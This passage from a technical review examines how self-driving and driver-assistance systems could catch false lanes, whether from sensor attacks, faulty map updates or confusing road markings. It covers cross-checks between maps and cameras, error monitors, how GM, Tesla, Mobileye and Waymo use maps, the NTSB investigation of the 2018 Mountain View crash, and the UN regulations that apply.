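Sixteen of the 48 studies propose combining sensors as a defense, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they demonstrated. In an earlier survey of 121 papers, *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization had been tested against a system with sensor fusion. Many published attacks may therefore be weaker against a real car than they appear, but there is also little evidence on how well a second sensor works as a defense.

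### How hard it is to coordinate

The 2025 survey traces each attack from the sensor to the car's movement to find where it would fail. The most important properties are how precisely the attacker controls the error and how continuously it lasts. Software that tracks objects or combines sensors can often absorb an error that lasts only one frame. The survey lists joint attacks on camera and lidar, or on satellite positioning and motion sensors, among the threats that researchers have barely explored.

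Faking a lane and a matching map together is harder than faking the lane alone. Suppose each succeeds in 95% of frames, independently. The false lane alone would last for 18 frames, the average time a road patch needed to bring OpenPilot to its lane line, in 40% of attempts (0.95¹⁸). Both would last that long in only 16% (0.95³⁶). The two errors would also have to agree closely enough to stay below the alarm threshold. A check that ignores brief mismatches would lose some of this protection. With FusionRipper, the attacker also had to wait for an unpredictable favorable moment.

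This argument fails when one cause misleads both sources. A shadow in view of both the lane detector and the online map can mislead them without coordinated attacks. The printed obstacle didn't require coordination either.

An attacker might also disable the check instead of fooling it. The 2025 *SoK* reports an experiment in which delaying the lidar data by one second made a fused detector miss a vehicle ten meters ahead. A delay could also disrupt a map check. At 30 meters per second, a position that is one second old is 30 meters behind the car. At the start of a bend with a 500-meter radius, the map would then show another 30 meters of straight road, while the real lane moves 0.9 meters sideways over that distance (30²/(2 × 500)), so the check would flag a correct lane. Timestamps and motion sensors can correct for delays the software knows about, so this is mainly a problem for checks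 that assume their data is current.

### Changing a stored map

An attacker at the roadside can't change a stored map, which is the best reason to prefer one, but maps need updates, and those can carry errors. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes HD maps that take in reports from other vehicles in real time. An attacker could invent large numbers of drivers with false positions, alter reports on their way to the map server, or tamper with the channel that sends data to the cars. The survey presents these attacks as possibilities and gives no success rates.

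Online maps give attackers another way to mislead cars, because some companies combine the maps drawn by many cars into a shared one. Lou and colleagues warn that a bad map uploaded this way could mislead every car that relies on the shared map, though their experiments did not test an upload.

Requiring many cars to agree before the shared map changes would stop most isolated errors. For example, a light that stands at the roadside for an hour would affect few of the reports. Agreement protects less well against errors that all the cars share. If they all run a network that draws nearly a third of asymmetric scenes as symmetric even without an attack, many of them could report the same missing exit. A surveyed map that changes only after a person or a different kind of sensor confirms the difference would avoid this, but would be slower to include real roadworks.

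### Watching the online map for errors

A car could also run a monitor that estimates whether the current online map is reliable and ignores the map when it isn't. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested such monitors over 4,439 frames on LaneSegNet, another network that draws lanes from cameras around the car. A map counted as bad if its lanes were on average more than 0.5 meters from the true ones.

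One monitor received only the finished map, including the length, curvature and width of each lane. It had an AUC of 82.5%, where guessing would give 50%. A monitor that used the network's internal signals reached 78.0%. Using both gave 81.1%, no measurable gain over the map alone. Carmakers could therefore monitor a supplier's network without access to its inner workings.

The accuracy is still too low for a dependable cross-check. The better monitor flagged a third of all frames. In the frames it didn't flag, the lanes were off by 0.43 meters on average, more than the 0.285 meters a car has to spare on a narrow local road. This average includes neighboring lanes and errors at the ends of lines, so the error in the car's own lane may be smaller. When the most suspicious 40% of frames were discarded, 23% of the remaining frames still had bad maps.

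The team tested ordinary errors but no attacks. Its measure would miss the errors that the attacks caused, because it compares only lanes that roughly match a real one and so ignores missing or invented lanes. A monitor that checks the shape of the map might also fail to flag a fork drawn as a straight road, since most roads are straight.

Bends may be difficult too. Advani and colleagues also monitored VAD, a network that plans a path directly from camera images. Their best monitor predicted whether the planned path would be more than a meter to the side of the human driver's path after three seconds, with an AUC of 91%. On sharply curved paths, the AUC fell to about 70%.

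The network's own uncertainty would be a poor substitute. Lou and colleagues measured it by running MapTR repeatedly with parts of the network switched off, much as Jiao and colleagues did for lane lines. The uncertainty averaged 0.46 when MapTR drew an asymmetric road as asymmetric, but only 0.18 when it wrongly drew one as symmetric.

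## Production cars: designs, rules and crash investigations

Carmakers describe their cars' cameras, radars and maps fairly freely, but they rarely explain what the software does when two of these sources disagree. A map may only limit where the driver can switch on the automation, or it may help to steer. It works as a cross-check only if the software can use it to reject a detected lane, and none of the carmakers below documents such a use.

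### Maps in production systems

GM's Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, has the map best suited to checking lanes. According to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026), survey vehicles with lidar record the roads, and every car downloads the resulting HD map. The software matches the map against the car's sensor data to locate the car down to the lane. GM says this helps the car better determine "what lane markings to expect and how to interpret them".

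A car could reject a detected lane marking that its map doesn't contain, but GM doesn't say that Super Cruise does this. *Super Cruise*, from GM's connected-services brand OnStar, states that satellite positioning and the map locate the car while a camera detects the marked lanes. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, a bulletin for service staff, adds that the lanes detected by the camera help the car steer. In a statement carried by LiDAR News' *GM to Double the Super Cruise Road Network*, GM says the system combines the map, cameras, radar and GPS through "sensor fusion". These descriptions fit a system that rejects lanes that conflict with the map, but they also fit one that blends the two without checking for conflicts. GM also doesn't specify which features it matches to the map. If they include lane lines, a false line might also shift the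 car's estimated position.

Drivers can engage Super Cruise only on mapped roads, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. In the Cadillac CT6, the system switches off if the map goes seven months without an update, according to GM TechLink's *Updating the Super Cruise Digital Map Module*. A road crew can move a lane overnight, so a map within that limit could still be wrong about where the lanes are. Restricting the system to mapped roads also doesn't prevent a sticker on one of those roads from creating a false lane.

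Tesla's position on maps has changed. In April 2019, Elon Musk called high-precision maps a "really bad idea" that makes a system brittle, according to 9to5Google's *Elon Musk criticizes LIDAR & HD mapping from Waymo, self-driving competitors*. He said Tesla had briefly tried precise lane lines, decided they were a huge mistake and dropped them. His criticism was only about precise maps.

By 2018, Tesla's software already seems to have used a map when controlling speed. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), contains two pieces of evidence. Before the crash, the car's owner had complained that a navigation fault stopped the cruise control from working, with the alert "maps not loaded", though service staff could not reproduce the fault. The owner's manual also warned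 that cruise control might slow the car near highway exits because of the limits of GPS. Neither detail suggests that the map affected the choice of lane.

Tesla now openly uses maps in its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is still Level 2. According to the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, FSD relies mainly on cameras but is more accurate with the latest map data. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, the company's head of AI lists maps among the inputs to FSD's neural network (Elluswamy, 2026). *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that Tesla was building its own maps to fix problems with speed limits and parking. These sources don't establish that Tesla's maps record lane lines to within centimeters or that the maps can override the cameras.

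Drivers can use FSD on any type of road, so the map does not limit where they can use it. Tesla's robotaxis stay within set service areas, which in April covered about 25 square miles in Houston and 245 in Austin, according to Electrek (2026). But a company can set a service boundary without making an HD map of the streets inside it.

Mobileye supplies cameras, chips and software to many carmakers, and builds a map from data that their cars send back. Volkswagen's Travel Assist uses this data to keep to a lane on roads where only one side has a painted line. The map guides the steering there because the camera detects too few markings. Volkswagen presents the feature as a remedy for missing lines, not false ones.

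OpenPilot's shipped model has no map input, so a map plays no part in its steering.

Level 4 companies depend on maps much more. Motional, which has run robotaxis in Las Vegas, says its centimeter-level maps let its cars keep driving when snow covers the lane markings. This suggests that a car that can drive without visible markings would probably not follow a false one very far. Waymo similarly said in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that its cars match what they detect to a stored map to find their position within 10 centimeters, so they don't have to rely on a single source such as lane markings.

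| System | Does a map limit where it works? | Does a map guide the steering? | Can a map veto a lane? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Super Cruise | Yes | Yes, at least by locating the car | Not documented, but plausible |
| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | No | Probably, as one input to the network | Not documented |
| Volkswagen Travel Assist with Mobileye data | No | Yes, where a line is missing | Not documented |
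| OpenPilot | No | No | No |
| Motional robotaxis | Yes | Yes | Not documented, but the cars can drive without visible lines |

### When the software reports no lane

All the map checks tested so far compare a map with a detected lane or with the car's position in it. Newer systems may not produce a separate lane estimate. Elluswamy describes a single large network that takes in camera video, maps, navigation and the car's own motion, and outputs only the next steering command and acceleration. As with OpenPilot's desired curvature, a check on such a system has to compare the car's intended path with the road.

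Checking a planned path is harder than comparing lanes, because a good path often leaves the lane. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a Tesla crosses into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a huge puddle, and in another, a robotaxi swerves around cyclists who have fallen in front of it. FSD also changes lanes without asking the driver to confirm. A check that flagged every departure from the mapped lane would raise a false alarm in all these cases.

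Small corrections are a problem too, at least for a check that looks at one moment only. Suppose a car has drifted 0.3 meters from the center of a straight lane and returns in two seconds, accelerating sideways for the first second and slowing its sideways movement in the next. For a maneuver of this kind that lasts T seconds, the distance is

y = aT²/4

so the sideways acceleration a is 0.3 m/s². At 30 meters per second, that requires a curvature of 0.3/30², or 0.00033 per meter. The gentlest false bend that takes a car to the highway lane line in 2.5 seconds has a curvature of only 0.00026. The harmless correction therefore bends more sharply than the dangerous path. They differ in what comes next, because the correction reverses after a second and the false bend goes on. A path check would have to examine the whole planned path or, if the network puts out only the next command, add up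 the differences over time as LD3 does.

The driver's route is a limited second source because there may be no such route to compare with the path. If the driver enters no destination, FSD chooses the most probable path itself or suggests a destination, according to Tesla.

Elluswamy mentions two features that resemble cross-checks. The network can also predict road boundaries, vehicles and traffic lights, and these predictions help developers find out why it made a mistake. A car could compare its path with the predicted boundaries as it drives, but the two would not be independent, because one network produces both. Each car also has two computers that run copies of the network and cross-check each other. This protects against a hardware failure, but two copies of one network viewing the same road would probably make the same mistake.

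Waymo's design allows more cross-checking. Its cars also run on a model trained from end to end, but the model has separate parts, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. One part combines lidar and camera data to locate objects and the road surface, and engineers can test it on its own. In principle, a monitor could check the planned path against that road surface, though training the parts together may give them common weaknesses.

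### The Mountain View crash

Ordinary road markings can form a false lane, even without an attacker or a stray marking. On the morning of March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X was driving south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot steering. The lane to its left was about to split off as an exit. A gore, a paved triangle that traffic is not supposed to enter, separated that exit lane from the Tesla's lane. The gore was 192 meters long, with a solid white line along each side and no markings inside, and it ended at a concrete barrier.

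The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log. Autopilot steered left 5.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 171 meters from the barrier. Two seconds later the car was centered in the gore. It was no longer following another vehicle, so it began to speed up from 62 mph toward the 75 mph the driver had set. It hit the barrier's damaged crash cushion at 71 mph (114 km/h). The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. The driver did not steer or brake, and died in the hospital.

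The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autopilot turned. The gore's right-hand line was worn and faded along its first half, while the left-hand line was much clearer. Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost the lane for a moment, or had picked up the stronger line on the far side of the gore. The sun was low and slightly to the left of the camera's view. The NTSB could not determine how much the sun affected the camera, though its investigators could easily see the lines in similar light.

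About 3.5 seconds before the crash, the car was tracking both edges of the gore and had what the NTSB called a "right high-confidence lane line", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*. An alarm triggered by low confidence, like the one by Jiao and colleagues, might have sounded when the software first lost the lane. It would have been less likely to sound once the car was in the gore, where the false lane had two real painted edges.

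Its width would have been a better clue, and a camera could have measured it without any second source. The gore was 5.3 meters wide at the barrier. If it widened steadily from its tip, its width s meters past the tip was

w = 5.3 × s/192

The supposed lane was about 2.2 meters wide where the car was centered in it, 78 meters past the tip of the gore. That is barely wider than the car, while the real lanes on that highway were 3.5 to 3.9 meters wide. At the car's speed, the gore's width would have been within that range for only about half a second. A check on width alone would raise some false alarms, however, because real lanes also widen at exits and toll plazas.

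An ordinary navigation map would probably not have helped. If the gore's right edge ran parallel to the highway lane, the middle of the gore was only 0.8 degrees off the lane's direction. Over LaneGuard's 20-meter window, that angle adds less than 3 m² to a metric that averages 28.6 m² in normal driving. LaneGuard's sideways shift would also have hidden that the car had left its lane.

An HD map with an accurate position would have made the error easy to detect. In the middle of the gore, the car was about 2.9 meters from the center of its proper lane, four times the difference that triggers LD3 in a single frame. The log shows a sideways acceleration of 1.2 m/s² at the start of the swerve. At that rate, the car would have been 0.7 meters off after 1.1 seconds, with 4.8 seconds left before impact. Detection at that point would have been late for keeping the car inside its lane but early enough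 to prevent the crash. Even after the car was centered in the gore, braking at LD3's 4 m/s² would have stopped it in 96 meters, and the barrier was 114 meters away.

The barrier was visible, with traffic cones and a fallen barricade in front of it. Tesla's collision warning and emergency braking used both camera and radar, but they were designed to detect vehicles, and the NTSB concluded that they did not detect the crash cushion. US tests of such systems at the time used only vehicles as targets and went no higher than 45 mph. An independent sensor could therefore have had the barrier in view even if no software was designed to detect it.

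### What the driver had already corrected

The driver knew that Autopilot could swerve at this spot. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB searched a month of the car's logs and found two similar swerves, on February 27 and March 19. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds.

On the day of the crash, the driver had a game open on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering into the gore and the driver failing to respond because he was distracted and relied too much on the system. It also blamed Tesla's weak monitoring of the driver. The earlier corrections suggest that an attentive driver was an effective check at this location, but also show that the check was fragile because it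 depended on the same person paying attention every morning.

If a car recorded corrections like those, where its driver twice pulled it back at the same place, it could warn the driver to pay attention there or stop relying on its lane detector. Cars could also use other drivers' corrections through a shared map. Human drivers had also misjudged the place. Eleven days before the crash, a Toyota Prius had entered the gore and hit the same crash cushion, which is why the cushion was already damaged. Vehicles had struck it at least five times in the three years before the Tesla did.

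Tesla changed Autopilot after the crash. Since June 2018, the software has required drivers to put their hands on the wheel immediately if it detects "unusual lane lines", or if it finds neither a valid lane nor a vehicle to follow. This is a documented check on the detected lane in a production car, similar to the warning that Jing and colleagues proposed three years later. But it tests the lane's appearance rather than comparing it with a second source, and Tesla did not define "unusual". Tesla also added a collision warning based on drivable space, the area ahead that is free to drive in. The NTSB did not know whether the changes to lane detection would have prevented the crash.

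California repainted the lines and, in July 2018, filled the gore with chevrons. Clearer markings help only if the lane detector has been trained to interpret them. Tesla told the NTSB that chevrons would have made no difference to the software in the crashed car but might help later versions.

### What the rules require

Four UN regulations are relevant to false lanes. They apply in Europe, Japan and many other markets, but not in the United States. None requires a second source of lane information.

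Besides limiting sideways acceleration, Regulation 79 requires a warning once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 15 seconds. The Tesla that crashed in Mountain View would have given its first visual warning after three minutes. The 15-second rule would not have helped in that crash, because the car stopped detecting the driver's hands only about six seconds before the impact.

Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems more broadly. The car must monitor whether drivers are looking at the road as well as whether they are holding the wheel. This requirement addresses the distraction in the Mountain View crash more directly, but it only improves the driver's supervision and adds no other check on the steering.

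Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring a cross-check. It covers Level 3 lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching the road until the car asks for help. The car must stay in its lane, and a single perception error should not lead to a hazard even if no part has failed. Comparing the lane with a map or lidar would be an obvious way to meet that requirement, but the manufacturer chooses the method and must convince the approval authority's testers that it works. The regulation will not apply to the system GM plans to sell in the US from 2028, which lets drivers look away from the road.

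Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to identify threats to their cars, assess the risks and reduce them. Its list of examples includes false satellite signals and tampering with a sensor's readings, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, but not stickers or projected light on the road. Manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that are not on the list, so an authority could reasonably ask how a car would cope with a false lane.

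The US NTSB can only make recommendations. In 2017 it asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and in 2020 it classified Tesla's response as unacceptable. At the time of the crash, Autopilot worked on any road where it could detect lane markings. A false lane can meet that condition by itself, whereas a map-based restriction would not depend on the lane detector.

### Counting false lanes in the field

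Public records are not enough to work out how often cars follow false lanes. The NTSB compared the Mountain View crash with three other Autopilot crashes, in which Teslas hit trucks that were crossing or blocking their way. Only the Mountain View crash involved a false lane, but one in four is not a reliable estimate of the rate because the NTSB chooses which crashes to investigate.

Drivers have reported failures similar to the one in Mountain View. *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that when the institute's manager of active safety testing drove a Model S on Autopilot, the car sometimes lost the lane markings and began to drift, and it crossed lines without a warning. The manager also points to a video from a driver in the Chicago area whose Model S nearly hit a barrier where a freeway divided.

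In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into FSD after reports that cars had run red lights, crossed double yellow lines or entered oncoming lanes. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. A report that a car entered the wrong lane also doesn't show whether the software interpreted the road incorrectly or interpreted it correctly but planned a bad path.

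Crash data often can't settle that question. When the NTSB investigated, US rules did not require event recorders to store data about partial automation, and manufacturers gave only limited access to the data they had. Investigators looked for the Tesla's two earlier swerves only because of the fatal crash. The car's log did not include its GPS position, so they had to infer from the driver's routine that the swerves had happened near the same gore.

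GM and Tesla publish broad figures for their systems but don't report lane errors separately. GM reports more than a billion miles driven with Super Cruise. Elluswamy cites 10 billion miles with FSD and says that it is twice as safe as manual driving. Tesla's release notes for FSD version 14.3.2, copied in EV Inventory's *Tesla 2026.2 Release Notes*, list a reduction in "unnecessary lane biasing" without giving its frequency or cause.

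Successful checks are even harder to count than failures. If Super Cruise's map has ever made a car ignore a false line, the car stayed in its lane and the driver noticed nothing. A driver who corrects a small drift usually leaves no public record either. An absence of recorded crashes could therefore mean that a check works, that drivers are correcting the errors, or that false lanes are rare. To tell these apart, carmakers would have to log each disagreement between the map and the camera and later determine which was wrong. GM's cars already have the map and camera this requires.
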